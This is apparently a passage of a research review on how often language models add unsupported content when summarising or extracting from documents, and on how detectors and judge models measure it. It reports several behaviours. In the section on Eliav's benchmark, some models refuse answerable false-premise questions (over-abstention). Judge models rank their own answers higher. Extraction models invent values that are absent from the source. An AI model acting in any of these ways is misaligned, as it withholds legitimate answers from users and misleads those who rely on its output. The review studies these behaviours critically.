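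The researchers then looked at summaries that people had labelled faithful even though each of the five judges had flagged at least one sentence. An annotator reviewed 78 sentences that all five judges had flagged and confirmed that 61 were unfaithful. This was a small check by one person, but it suggests that people overlook isolated errors in otherwise good summaries. A detector that misses the same errors could therefore score well against human labels.

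Some benchmarks require marking the exact words that are wrong, but annotators can disagree about where an error begins and ends. One might mark "30 days" and another "with payment due in 30 days". Belikova and Rykov examined 376 cases in which one person's marking lay entirely inside the text that other people had marked. The average score was 0.032 out of 1 on a measure that requires identical boundaries and 0.605 on one based on overlapping characters. Their own measure accepts any marking inside the larger marked text, so by design it gave 1.000.

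### Classifiers and judge models

Some classifiers are trained specifically to detect unsupported content. The best-known is the Hughes Hallucination Evaluation Model (HHEM) from Vectara, a company that sells software for answering questions from documents. HHEM scores how well a source supports a response, from 0 (no support) to 1 (full support). Vectara counts a summary as hallucinated if it scores below 0.5, and its public leaderboard shows the share of such summaries for each model. That share excludes refusals, and the leaderboard separately shows how many articles each model summarised.

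Vectara's *Hallucination Detection* compares the open and commercial versions of HHEM on news summaries from RAGTruth, a human-labeled collection. At every source length, the commercial HHEM-2.3 caught at least 75.8% of the hallucinated summaries, while the open HHEM-2.1 caught at most 37.7%. Vectara sells the commercial version, so it has an interest in showing a large gap, but the open version's weak result matters to anyone who uses it as a free detector.

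The other common detector is a judge model, which needs no special training and which a developer can replace when a better model appears.

In *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards*, Tamber, Bao and colleagues (2025) compared both kinds on FaithBench, the collection of difficult summaries described earlier. Most of the team worked at Vectara. They used balanced accuracy, the average of the share of unfaithful summaries that a detector flags and the share of faithful summaries that it passes. A detector that flagged everything, or nothing, would score 50%.

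| Detector | Whole summary at once | Claim by claim |
|---|---|---|
| HHEM-2.1-Open | 52.6% | 66.7% |
| GPT-4o as judge, best prompt | 65.9% | 65.3% |
| o3-mini-high as judge, best prompt | 68.8% | 67.4% |
| FaithJudge, using o3-mini-high | 84.0% | Not reported |

Splitting summaries into claims helped HHEM a great deal here, but it did not help the judge models. Across four collections, GPT-4o averaged 77.4% with its best prompt for whole summaries and 73.0% on individual claims.

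These figures are lower than a developer should expect on ordinary text, because Bao and colleagues picked out difficult articles using detectors that included the open HHEM and GPT-4o. On RAGTruth summaries, GPT-4o reached 85.1%. Scores also depend on how doubtful cases are treated. The original FaithBench paper counted questionable summaries as hallucinated and benign ones as consistent, and GPT-4o scored 56.29%. Tamber and colleagues left out both groups and used the majority label instead of the worst one. GPT-4o scored 62.5% in their test, with a prompt from the same source.

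### Showing the judge labelled examples

FaithJudge, which Tamber and colleagues introduced in the same paper, adds other models' summaries of the same article to the judge model's prompt, along with the hallucinations that people marked in those summaries. FaithBench has ten summaries of each article, so the researchers could show the judge nine and test it on the tenth.

With o3-mini-high as the judge, FaithJudge flagged 322 of 396 unwanted summaries (81%) and passed 176 of 203 consistent ones (87%), which gives the balanced accuracy of 84.0% in the table. It flagged about half of the summaries in the grey areas, 34 of 84 benign ones and 38 of 67 questionable ones. In a separate test on the leaderboard's articles, the researchers counted benign and questionable summaries as unfaithful too, and balanced accuracy was 77.6%, compared with 65.2% for the same judge without examples.

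A conference poster by Tamber and colleagues gives an example of how fine the distinctions can be. A news report describes paraxylene as "a reportedly carcinogenic chemical", and Grok-3's summary omits the word "reportedly". FaithJudge flagged that omission. It also flagged the summary's statement that a factory was relocated from Xiamen, because the report says the factory was originally "slated for" that city. The first objection is sound, but the second is debatable because the report also mentions a decision to relocate the factory.

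FaithJudge requires several human-labelled summaries of each source. That suits a leaderboard, where every new model summarises the same articles, but not an accounts department checking a new invoice. Some of the improvement may also come from the judge copying the annotators' standards, including their mistakes. Tamber and colleagues noticed some wrong labels in FaithBench.

### Long sources and unreliable labels

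FaithBench articles are mostly a few hundred words long. *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* (Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues, 2026), published at the computational linguistics conference ACL, introduced a test with longer sources, called TRIVIA+. It has 3,224 samples, each with a question, reference material and a model's answer. The reference material averages 9,300 characters, with a maximum of 94,000. Human annotators found hallucinations in 35% of the answers, but this rate is not representative because the researchers deliberately picked questions on which one model's answer shared few words with the expected answer.

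They report F1, the combined measure of precision and recall, for several detectors at different source lengths:

| Detector | Under 1,000 characters | 1,000 to 5,000 | Over 5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet as judge | 0.712 | 0.722 | 0.621 |
| SelfCheckGPT with Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.739 | 0.732 | 0.508 |
| Mistral 7B, fine-tuned as a detector | 0.725 | 0.702 | 0.504 |

SelfCheckGPT generates several answers to the same question and treats disagreement among them as a sign of hallucination. All the detectors did worse on the longest sources, but the plain judge model's performance fell the least. These sources start at about two pages, which is much shorter than many contracts. Length alone may not explain the drop, because in Vectara's comparison the open HHEM did worse on longer interview transcripts but better on longer council meetings, where its balanced accuracy rose from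 63.4% to 78.6%.

People also found TRIVIA+ hard. After two rounds of training, individual annotators were correct about 77% of the time. When two annotators agreed, they were correct about 89% of the time, so Chen and colleagues collected up to six votes per sample.

Detector scores on HaluEval and TRIVIA+ also give a reason to distrust tests with planted errors. HaluEval, the older benchmark, uses false answers that a model wrote on request, while the errors in TRIVIA+ arose naturally. A detector fine-tuned for HaluEval scored an F1 of 0.996, but the same method reached only 0.663 on TRIVIA+.

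Unreliable labels can distort a detector's score in either direction. Chen and colleagues tested a judge with three worked examples in its prompt. Its F1 was 0.692 against the human labels, but 0.929 against labels from the plain judge model. The two judges had almost the same prompt and presumably made many of the same mistakes, which counted as correct in the second comparison. When the researchers instead flipped 15% of the human labels at random, the F1 fell to 0.613.

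Bad labels in the training data did less damage. The fine-tuned detector's F1 dropped from 0.663 to between 0.631 and 0.643, and the judge with examples barely changed. Random flips gave the fine-tuned detector its lowest F1, which contradicts the paper's introduction, where errors concentrated on particular samples are described as much more harmful than random ones.

Labels can also be wrong when a benchmark aims to measure factual errors but bases its labels on agreement with a reference text. *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (2026) examines benchmarks of this kind. They label a true statement a hallucination if it is missing from the reference, so most of their labelling mistakes overcount hallucinations.

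### Correcting for the detector's mistakes

Even a fairly good detector can give a misleading estimate of the share of unfaithful summaries when they are rare. Suppose 5% of 2,000 summaries are unfaithful, and the detector catches 80% of these but wrongly flags 5% of the faithful ones. It would flag 80 unfaithful summaries and 95 faithful ones, giving an estimated rate of 8.75% instead of 5%.

| | Summaries | Flagged |
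|---|---|---|
| Unfaithful | 100 | 80 |
| Faithful | 1,900 | 95 |
| Total | 2,000 | 175 |

The detector flags 175 of 2,000 summaries, or 8.75%, and more than half of those flags are false alarms. It would flag 5% of summaries even from a model that never wrote an unfaithful one. The detector also understates the differences between models. A model with a true rate of 10%, twice the rate of this one, would have 12.5% of its summaries flagged, which is only 1.4 times 8.75%.

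Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend a correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for imperfect tests. The reported rate combines the unfaithful summaries that the detector catches with the faithful ones that it flags:

reported rate = true rate × catch rate + (1 − true rate) × false-alarm rate

Solving for the true rate gives the form in *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026):

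true rate = (reported rate − false-alarm rate) ÷ (catch rate − false-alarm rate)

In the example, this is (8.75% − 5%) ÷ (80% − 5%), or 3.75 ÷ 75, which is 5%.

In practice, a developer has to estimate the catch rate and the false-alarm rate by having people label a sample of summaries, and errors in those estimates carry over into the result. Suppose people label 100 faithful and 100 unfaithful summaries and find the rates above. The 95% interval around the corrected 5% then runs from 0% to almost 11%, using Lee and colleagues' variance formula without their small-sample adjustments. With 1,000 labelled faithful summaries instead of 100, the interval shrinks to between about 2.6% and 7.4%. Labelling more unfaithful summaries would hardly help, because nearly all the uncertainty comes from the false-alarm rate. Lee and colleagues offer a method for dividing the labelling effort between the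 two groups.

The correction also assumes that the detector makes mistakes at the same rate on the summaries being tested as on the labelled sample. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows how this can fail when a developer compares two models. Suppose 5% of model A's summaries and 4% of model B's contain unsupported content, but the detector's false-alarm rate is 5% on A's summaries and 8% on B's, perhaps because B paraphrases more. The detector flags 8.75% of A's summaries and 10.88% of B's. If the developer corrects both figures with the error rates measured on A, the estimates are 5% for A and 7.8% for B, so B looks clearly worse even though it is the better model.

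Fiedler found such a reversal in real data, where judges marked answers to exam questions. Fiedler suggests checking Youden's J, the catch rate minus the false-alarm rate, which is 0.75 in the example above. On biology questions, the judge Mistral Large had a J of 0.38 for one model's answers and 0.09, close to guessing, for the other's. Fiedler advises measuring J separately for each model before correcting a comparison, though this loses some of the labeling savings of a shared correction.

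Researchers already use the correction with assumptions they cannot test. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used GPT-5.4 to judge whether pairs of peer-review comments were similar. The model correctly identified 61 of 70 similar pairs and 91 of 94 dissimilar pairs in a labelled set of 164, and the researchers used these figures to correct its judgements on 65,704 pairs. In every labelled pair, at least one comment was not written by a human, so the paper assumes that the model's error rates are the same for pairs of human comments.

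*Catching One in Five* (2026), about agents that handle customer transactions, describes a judge that found no failures in a batch although its recall was only about 20%, and argues that such a result puts no upper limit on the true failure rate without independent human data. That is right if nobody has measured the judge's recall on comparable cases. If its recall were 20% on those cases, finding no failures in 1,000 of them would make a true rate above about 1.5% unlikely.

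### When the judge changes

Tamber and colleagues used the FaithJudge method to have each of three models grade the same set of responses, including its own. The table converts their counts into shares of the leaderboard's 511 responses per model.

| Model being graded | Judge: o3-mini-high | Judge: Gemini 2.0 Flash | Judge: Llama 4 Maverick |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 10.2% | 6.1% | 13.9% |
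| o3-mini-high | 12.5% | 5.7% | 18.4% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 20.5% | 14.1% | 21.5% |

The hallucination rate for o3-mini-high is more than three times as high under the strictest judge as under the most lenient, though the responses are the same. The ranking of the three models changes much less: Llama is last under every judge, and the other two swap places only under Gemini, by two responses. A statement that a model "hallucinates 6% of the time" therefore means little unless the judge is named.

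The ranking is less reliable when more models are compared. Tamber and colleagues compared ten models, which form 45 pairs, and found that FaithJudge ranked six pairs in the opposite order from the human labels. Vectara's existing leaderboard, which used HHEM, reversed 16. Bao and colleagues had earlier described that leaderboard's order as generally in line with the human one, so the size of the mismatch probably depends on the articles and the version of the leaderboard.

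Newer judge models also disagree. In *Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality* (2026), GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored the faithfulness of the same 80 answers. Their scores agreed moderately, and GPT-5.1's were slightly higher on average. In a separate comparison, changing the grading procedure left the broad tiers of systems the same but changed the exact ranking within them.

A judge may also favour its own work. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), eight models answered medical questions and then ranked all eight answers. Every model ranked its own answer higher than the other models did, by 1.22 positions on average. Tamber and colleagues' small table shows no such pattern, since Gemini ranked itself second and both other judges ranked it first. The tasks differ, and a judge's preferences may matter less when it checks a summary against a source than when it decides which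 medical answer is best. A developer can avoid much of the risk by using several judges, or one from a different company than the model under test.

### Building documents from known facts

Testers can also avoid detectors altogether by writing the documents for the test. *Scalable and Reliable Evaluation of AI Knowledge Retrieval Systems* (Roig, 2026) describes RIKER, a method that starts with a database of invented people, companies and contracts. Software then fills in templates to produce leases, sales reports and staff evaluations that agree with one another. Because the documents are generated from the database, the tester knows what each one contains and what it leaves out.

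This makes absent-fact probes easy to write. One kind asks about a person or company that appears in none of the documents, and the only right answer is "unknown". Another asks for an optional detail that a particular document lacks, such as the pet deposit in a lease with no clause about pets. Ordinary code can score both, which avoids judge bias and disagreement between annotators. The number of missing facts, which is the denominator of the fabrication rate, is also known exactly. For example, a developer could generate 1,000 invoices in Marlow's style, leave the purchase-order number off 300 of them, and count how many of those 300 have a purchase-order number in the extracted output.

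The tester can also generate new documents if a model might have seen the old ones in training. Roig ran four models on four sets of documents with the same structure but different names and dates. The best models' accuracy varied by less than 2%, and the models' ranking stayed the same. No language model writes the documents, which matters because a model may handle text from a similar model more easily. *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (2026) uses the same method on a larger scale.

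Roig describes any specific answer about a nonexistent person as unambiguous fabrication, because the model cannot have retrieved it. The answer as a whole is unsupported, but the value in it may still come from the documents. A model asked for the rent of a landlord who doesn't exist might give the rent of one with a similar name. A developer would fix this mix-up between records differently from a tendency to make up numbers.

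The main drawback of synthetic documents is that they are less realistic. A generated invoice either has a purchase-order number or doesn't. A real one might have "Your ref: 20931" in a corner, or a number in faded handwriting, and two clerks could disagree about whether it counts. Roig accepts that good results on synthetic documents don't guarantee good results on real ones, but argues that a system that can't extract known facts from synthetic documents will fail on real ones. That claim is a little too strong, since a model could do badly on an odd template and well on the forms a company actually receives.

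The method also works best for questions with short answers. Code can recognise "unknown" or a rent of £900, but it cannot easily detect an invented pet policy in a 200-word summary of the same lease. An evaluator still needs a person, a classifier or a judge model for that.

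## How often do models add unsupported content when they summarise or answer from documents?

Published rates of unsupported content range from 0% to more than 70%, depending on the model, the documents, the questions and the scoring. The main public figures for summaries come from Vectara's leaderboard, which uses the company's HHEM classifier. Two large experiments from 2026 asked models about facts missing from the documents and got almost opposite results.

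### Summaries on Vectara's leaderboard

Vectara's *Cut the Bull Detecting Hallucinations in Large Language Models* describes the original leaderboard, in which models had to summarise about 1,000 documents, including CNN and Daily Mail news articles, without adding information. In Vectara's *Hallucination Leaderboard* for August 2025, the best models added unsupported information in only 0.6% to 1.3% of summaries. Over 1,000 summaries, a model with a true rate of 1% could easily score from 0.4% to 1.6% by chance, so the order of the leading models meant little.

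In November 2025 Vectara replaced the documents with 7,731 articles of up to 32,000 tokens, from fields such as law, medicine, finance and technology. It classes 3,792 of them as low in complexity and 3,939 as high. One low-complexity article is a journalist's account of having panic attacks. One high-complexity article, from an electronic device's reference manual, describes how the state of certain pins determines the device's boot order. Vectara keeps the collection private, which makes it harder for developers to train on the articles but also prevents outsiders from checking the verdicts.

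The new prompt includes a strict form of the rule against fabrication. The model must use only the information in the passage, without inferring anything or drawing on its own knowledge. The summary can't be longer than 20% of the original. If the text is unreadable or insufficient, the model must reply with a fixed sentence saying it can't summarise the text.

Even with these instructions, the lowest rate at launch was 3.3%, for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. Gemini 3 Pro, which Google had just released, had a rate of 13.6%. Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5, Grok-4, GPT-OSS-120B and DeepSeek-R1 were all above 10%. Newer models have since replaced most of these.

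Vectara attributes the higher rates to the harder articles, and its own breakdown supports this. With the same prompt and detector, models hallucinated more on complex articles than on simple ones, and generally more on long articles than on short ones. Length would raise the rate even if models made no more errors per claim. Suppose each claim in a summary has a 0.5% chance of being unsupported, and the detector flags any summary with at least one such claim. A summary with 10 claims then has a 5% chance of being flagged, and one with 60 claims has a 26% chance.

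But Vectara also rewrote the prompt when it changed the articles, and it may have changed the detector. It named HHEM-2.1 on the August leaderboard but mentioned only its commercial HHEM in the launch post. A detector that catches more errors would raise every model's rate. Vectara did not publish results for the old articles with the new prompt and detector, so nobody can tell how much of the rise comes from each change.

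False alarms could account for all of Flash-Lite's 3.3%, the lowest rate. This would happen if Flash-Lite never wrote an unfaithful summary and HHEM wrongly flagged 3.3% of its faithful ones. At the same false-alarm rate, most of the 13.6% of Gemini 3 Pro's summaries that HHEM flagged would be unfaithful, although HHEM may wrongly flag that model's summaries more often because of their wording.

The rate also excludes refusals, which adds uncertainty. Vectara limited its list of the top 25 models to those that summarised at least 95% of the articles. If a model skipped 5% of the articles and would have added unsupported content to all of those summaries, a reported rate of 3.3% would become about 8%. That increase is the worst case, but it is larger than most of the differences between neighbouring models on a list like this.

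Vectara remarks that models known for their reasoning did badly, but doesn't test why. The ban on inference may be one reason. A capable model summarising the device manual might explain what a setting is for when the passage doesn't, and the explanation could be correct and useful. Bao and colleagues would probably call that a benign addition. Vectara's rate doesn't separate benign additions from invented facts, so a buyer can't tell whether Gemini 3 Pro invented facts in 13.6% of its summaries or often explained too much.

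The choice of detector matters even more for older models. OpenAI's o3-mini-high had a rate of 0.8% on the August leaderboard. *EMNLP 2025 FaithJudge Poster* (2025) lists the same model at 12.52% on the leaderboard that uses FaithJudge, the judge model that sees human-labelled examples. That is almost sixteen times as high, but the detector alone doesn't account for the gap, because FaithJudge's leaderboard also uses different source texts. Of the 12 models listed there, Gemini 2.5 Flash had the lowest rate, at 6.26%, and Qwen2.5-72B the highest, at 20.74%.

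### Questions about things that do not exist

Roig's larger study with the RIKER method, *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?*, avoids detectors by generating the documents from a database. It appeared in March 2026 and covers 35 open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The documents filled 32,000, 128,000 or 200,000 tokens, or very roughly 24,000, 96,000 or 150,000 words. Models that couldn't accept the longer lengths were tested only at shorter ones.

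The study used 172 billion tokens, but 170.65 billion of these were input, so the total reflects how much the models had to read more than how many answers they gave. Roig does not state the number of absent-fact probes. The published percentages for 32,000 tokens are consistent with 126 probes that each model answered eight times, which would make 1,008 answers at each setting.

The fabrication rate is the share of these probes that a model got wrong, combining probes about nonexistent people and companies with those about missing details. The rates below are from the temperature setting and hardware that gave each model its lowest result.

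| Length of documents | Models tested | Lowest rate | Median of the published rates | Models under 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32,000 tokens | 35 | 1.19% (GLM 4.5) | 25.8% | 7 |
| 128,000 tokens | 26 | 3.19% (GLM 4.5) | 30.1% | 5 |
| 200,000 tokens | 11 | 10.25% (Qwen3 Next 80B) | 41.0% | 0 |

A developer would usually do worse than this, because nobody knows the best setting for a model before testing it.

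The rows also cover different models. The abstract's claim that fabrication nearly triples between 32,000 and 128,000 tokens describes only the lowest rate, which rose from 1.19% to 3.19%. The median for the 26 models tested at both lengths rose from 26.5% to 30.1%. Among the 11 models tested at all three lengths, the median fell slightly from 23.3% at 32,000 tokens to 22.1% at 128,000, then rose to 41.0% at 200,000.

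No model stayed below 10% at 200,000 tokens, partly because of which models were tested at that length. Of the five models below 10% at 128,000 tokens, four were not tested at 200,000. The fifth, Qwen3 Next 80B, reached 10.25%.

Some of the increases are too large for any of this to explain. GLM 4.6 fabricated on 7.04% of probes at 32,000 tokens, 13.75% at 128,000 and 69.53% at 200,000. GLM 4.7's rate fell from 16.27% to 10.42% between the first two lengths, then rose to 46.73% at 200,000. A company that had tested either model only up to 128,000 tokens would not have seen the sharp rise at 200,000.

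The fabrication rate excludes wrong counts and totals across several documents, which Roig reports separately. Qwen3 Coder 480B correctly answered 93.07% of questions about such counts and totals at 32,000 tokens and 60.70% at 200,000. If Marlow's customer asked how much it had spent on toner over a year of invoices, a wrong total would also be unsupported content and could do as much harm as an invented purchase-order number.

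### Finding facts and leaving gaps

At 32,000 tokens, Llama 3.1 70B and GLM 4.5 Air were about equally good at answering questions about a fact in a single document, with 89.95% and 91.07% correct. But Llama fabricated on 53.04% of the probes, compared with only 5.75% for GLM. A test that included only questions with an answer would show almost no difference between the two models.

Roig concludes that the two abilities are distinct and only weakly correlated. The example supports the first claim, but the study's table contradicts the second. Across the 35 models, the correlation between finding facts and fabricating is about −0.69 (−1 would mean that the two always move in opposite directions), so models that are better at finding facts usually fabricate less. But this doesn't help much in predicting how often a particular good fact-finder will fabricate. Among the 21 models that found more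 than 88% of the facts, fabrication rates ranged from 1.88% to 53.04%.

A model could be good at finding facts but poor at saying when one is missing, or the reverse, because the two tasks call for different behaviour. To find a fact, a model has to locate one passage and copy from it, whereas to say that a fact is missing, it has to search all the text and refrain from offering the nearest match. Training that rewards a model for always giving an answer would help with the first task and harm the second. Roig suspects that the makers of the GLM and MiniMax models trained them specifically to resist fabrication, but the study doesn't examine how the models were trained.

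Roig also argues that a model's family predicts fabrication better than its size does, and describes the rates of Llama 3.1 405B (26.51%) and Llama 3.1 8B (39.98%) as similar. That difference is considerable, though the 70B model had a higher rate than both. Size clearly mattered among the original Qwen3 models. The rate fell from 57.44% with 4 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) to 27.48% with 8 billion and about 21% with 14 or 32 billion. Training also mattered, since a later version of the 4-billion-parameter model had a rate of only 25.30%.

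### Does lowering the temperature help?

Many developers set a model's temperature to 0 for extraction. Temperature controls how randomly a model chooses each token, and at 0 it always takes the most probable one. Roig tested temperatures of 0, 0.4, 0.7 and 1.0 in 90 combinations of model, document length and hardware. The fabrication rate was lowest at 0 in 42 combinations (47%) and at a higher setting in the other 48 (53%). Roig concludes that setting the temperature to 0 can increase hallucination for most models.

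That conclusion doesn't follow, because the comparison sets one temperature against the best of three others. If temperature made no difference, the three higher settings would together win about 75% of the time. They won 53%, so a temperature of 0 did better than expected by chance.

The effect is also small for most models. Choosing the temperature and hardware that minimised fabrication, instead of those that maximised overall accuracy, lowered Llama 3.1 70B's fabrication rate from 53.04% to 49.50%.

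Long documents provide a better argument against temperature 0. Some models get stuck repeating themselves until they hit the output limit, and at temperature 0 they have no randomness to break the loop. With 128,000 tokens of documents, this happened in 14.05% of Llama 3.1 8B's responses at temperature 0 and in 2.05% at 1.0. For GLM 4.7 at 200,000 tokens, the figures were 2.59% and 0.05%. A company loses an answer each time this happens, but it can detect the failure easily, unlike a fabricated value.

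Small differences between models in this study may be noise. Qwen3 235B had a fabrication rate of 24.01% on one server and 21.63% on another with the same hardware and settings. DeepSeek V3.1 had a rate of 6.35% on Nvidia's chips and 14.38% on AMD's. Roig suspects a difference in software versions, since the AMD servers ran the model with a version about two months older. Two companies using the same model could therefore get quite different rates.

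### An experiment with no fabrication at all

*Prompt Design at Scale* (Eliav, July 2026) reported the opposite result. Its experiment, part of the VeyraBench benchmark, also uses synthetic text that no language model wrote. The text describes 8,780 invented solar systems, guilds and creatures, each with details such as a discoverer or a founding year. Five models answered questions about portions of the text: Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and two Qwen models with 27 and 35 billion parameters. The portions ranged from 2,000 to 512,000 tokens, with a maximum of 128,000 for Haiku and the Qwen models.

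In 5,760 responses to questions about a fact that the text never gives, no model invented an answer. This is weaker evidence than 5,760 different questions would provide, because there were at most 120 (20 at each of six lengths), each asked three times, in four formats and of several models. If the 5,760 responses were independent, a true fabrication rate above about 0.05% would be unlikely. If the 120 questions are the real sample, up to 2.5% of questions of this kind could cause a fabrication and Eliav might still have seen none.

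Declining was also the only correct response to these questions, so the result should be compared with how the models handled answerable questions.

Eliav included two kinds. Recall questions simply ask for a fact in the text. False-premise questions state a wrong value and ask whether it is right. One, for instance, gives the width of a star as 500 thousand kilometres when the text has 412 thousand. A model should correct the mistake. Models seldom agreed with the false value, and Eliav found only 19 cases in the whole dataset. In the worst combination of model, length and format, 5 of 60 responses agreed (8.3%). Instead, as the text got longer, models increasingly refused to answer:

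| Model | 2,000 tokens | 64,000 | 128,000 | 512,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0% | 70.4% | 89.6% | n/a |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 15.4% | 31.7% | 21.7% | 78.8% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0.4% | 0.4% | 4.2% | 25.0% |
| Qwen 27B | 0.8% | 12.5% | 36.2% | n/a |
| Qwen 35B | 3.8% | 8.8% | 15.4% | n/a |

Only the two Claude models refused at the rates of 79% to 90% highlighted in the paper's abstract. These refusals are over-abstention, since the text contains the true value. For example, a model would be over-abstaining if it declined to say whether Marlow's invoice was dated 5 November when the invoice shows 3 November.

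Eliav acknowledges that a habit of refusing may partly explain Haiku's fabrication rate of zero, at least in very long texts. It can't be the full explanation, because with 2,000 tokens Haiku refused none of the false-premise questions and still fabricated nothing. With 64,000 tokens it refused 70.4% of them but answered at least 98% of the recall questions correctly. The habit seems to affect questions that contain a false statement much more than plain requests for a fact, and extraction consists mostly of plain requests.

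The evidence is weaker at the longest lengths. With 512,000 tokens in Markdown, a simple notation for headings and lists, Sonnet 5 answered 40 of 60 recall questions correctly. In about 15 of the 20 failures, it said it had insufficient information. A model that wrongly declines about a quarter of answerable questions will probably also decline some unanswerable ones out of the same caution.

The layout of the text unexpectedly affected recall. At 128,000 tokens, Haiku answered between 81.7% and 86.7% of questions correctly when the facts were in Markdown, a table or ordinary sentences, but only 38.3% when they were in plain lines without markup. Sonnet 5, however, did best with plain lines at 512,000 tokens, answering 86.7% correctly. A developer who converts documents to text before extraction could therefore lose many values through a seemingly trivial formatting choice, and can't rely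 on results from a different model to make that choice.

### Why the two results differ

Differences between the models could explain the gap. Roig ran the tests around Christmas 2025 on models from that year and earlier, while two of Eliav's five, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, are newer. But both of Eliav's Qwen models also had a rate of zero, and Qwen3 32B, which is of similar size, fabricated on 21.03% of Roig's probes even at its best setting. If the models explain the gap, fairly small open-weight models must have improved greatly within a few months. Eliav lists the two Qwen models only as "qwen_27b" and "qwen_35b", without giving their generation.

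A third test suggests that newer models still sometimes fabricate. In *HALC-Bench*, Dilmegani asked models 204 questions about a metric that does not exist in a long document. In the results updated in August 2026, GPT-5.5 scored 98.1%, Gemini 3.1 Pro 96.6% and Claude Opus 4.8 81.4%. Claude Fable 5 scored 100%, but it ran as an agent, so its score isn't directly comparable. If every lost point is a fabrication, Opus 4.8 fabricated on 18.6% of the questions, although it comes from the same company as two of the models that never fabricated in Eliav's test.

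The type of question probably affects the fabrication rate a good deal. Eliav always asked for a missing detail about something the text does describe. Each kind of entity has a fixed set of details, so a detail missing for one solar system is probably missing for all of them, and a model has no similar value nearby to copy. In Roig's documents, one lease may have no pet deposit while the next lease has one. Roig also asked about people and companies that don't exist, whose names a model might confuse with real entries. Roig doesn't publish separate rates for missing details and nonexistent entities, but if the missing details produced almost no fabrication, the two studies would largely agree.

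Invoices are more like Roig's leases in this respect. Marlow's invoice has no purchase-order number, but the customer's other suppliers print one on theirs, so a model that receives a whole batch of invoices could fill the gap with a number from another supplier's invoice.

Differences in scoring explain less of the gap between the two studies. Roig counts every wrong response to a probe as a fabrication, so a garbled reply might raise the rate, while Eliav counts only specific invented answers. However, at 32,000 tokens most of Roig's models hit the output limit in fewer than 1% of responses, so unfinished replies could not produce a median fabrication rate of 25.8%.

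The remaining possible explanation is the prompt, but neither paper includes the instructions given with the questions. A single sentence telling the model to say when a fact is missing could account for a large part of the gap if only one study used it. Sonnet 5's repeated "insufficient information" might come from such a sentence, though models also use the phrase without being told to. Running the same models on both sets of questions, with and without the sentence, would be an easy way to measure its effect.

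Until someone does, neither the 25.8% nor the 0% is a good estimate for a company's own documents. The table lists the main rates and what each one counts. The rates for Dilmegani are 100% minus the published score.

| Source | Model | Date | Task | Rate | Denominator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vectara | Leading models | August 2025 | Summarise short documents | 0.6% to 1.3% | Summaries of about 1,000 documents, without refusals |
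| Vectara | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | November 2025 | Summarise articles of up to 32,000 tokens | 3.3% | Summaries of 7,731 articles, without refusals |
| Vectara | Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | Same | 13.6% | Same |
| *EMNLP 2025 FaithJudge Poster* | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2025 | Respond from a supplied text | 6.26% | 511 responses |
| Roig | GLM 4.5 | March 2026 | Absent-fact probes, 32,000 tokens | 1.19% | Probably 1,008 answers |
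| Roig | Median of 35 models | March 2026 | Same | 25.8% | Same, for each model |
| Roig | Qwen3 Next 80B | March 2026 | Absent-fact probes, 200,000 tokens | 10.25% | Number of answers not published |
| Eliav | Five models | July 2026 | Absent-fact probes, 2,000 to 512,000 tokens | 0% | 5,760 answers to at most 120 questions |
| Dilmegani | GPT-5.5 | August 2026 | Find a metric missing from a long document | 1.9% | 204 questions |
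| Dilmegani | Claude Opus 4.8 | August 2026 | Same | 18.6% | 204 questions |

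## How often do extraction systems invent values in practice?

Most of the absent-fact probes described above used synthetic documents, so the researchers knew exactly what was missing. Teams that extract data from real licences, scientific papers and court judgments rarely know this, and they usually report all wrong values together. Their studies still show how invented values get into a database, and how often a value that looks invented is actually a different kind of error.

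### Small models that filled the blanks

*Scaling Open-Weight Large Language Models for Hydropower Regulatory Information Extraction* (Yoon, Ashraf and colleagues, 2025) tested seven open-weight models on eight American hydropower licences. The models had to extract 17 fields, such as the dam's name, minimum river flow and generating capacity, and the prompt instructed them to return null where the information was absent.

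The researchers cut the licences into 209 overlapping passages of 1,000 words and asked for all 17 fields from each passage. A licence probably gives a detail such as the dam's capacity in only a few places, so most fields were probably absent from most passages. The table shows the results when a model extracted all the fields in a single step.

| System | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 0.6B | 0.211 | 0.975 |
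| Llama 1B | 0.189 | 0.987 |
| Llama 3B | 0.210 | 0.950 |
| Qwen 14B | 0.629 | 0.490 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 0.697 | 0.575 |
| Qwen 32B | 0.691 | 0.862 |
| Llama 70B | 0.586 | 0.875 |
| Rule-based program | 0.419 | 0.795 |

The three smallest models have the highest recall, but a model can achieve high recall by filling in every field. If a passage contains two of the 17 values and a model fills in all 17 fields, its recall may be perfect, but at least 15 of its answers are invented and its precision is at most 12%. The perfect recall in some runs also suggests that wrong values lowered precision but not recall, since a model with 0.6 billion parameters can hardly have copied every figure correctly. Under that scoring, a model that never returns null always has a recall of 1.

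Yoon and colleagues summarise the small models' results as recall of 0.929 to 1.000 with precision of 0.151 to 0.432, but the run with a precision of 0.432 had a recall of only 0.616, which is outside that recall range. In the nine small-model extraction runs with recall above 0.92, precision was between 0.151 and 0.272, so 73% to 85% of the values they returned did not match the answer key.

Some of these mismatches will be wrong values for fields that the passage did contain, rather than inventions, and others may be errors in the key, which GPT-4o mini wrote. The key's first version rejected so many values that too few were left for a meaningful comparison, so the researchers adjusted the settings until it accepted more. The large gap between small and large models is probably real despite these problems, but the exact percentages may be wrong.

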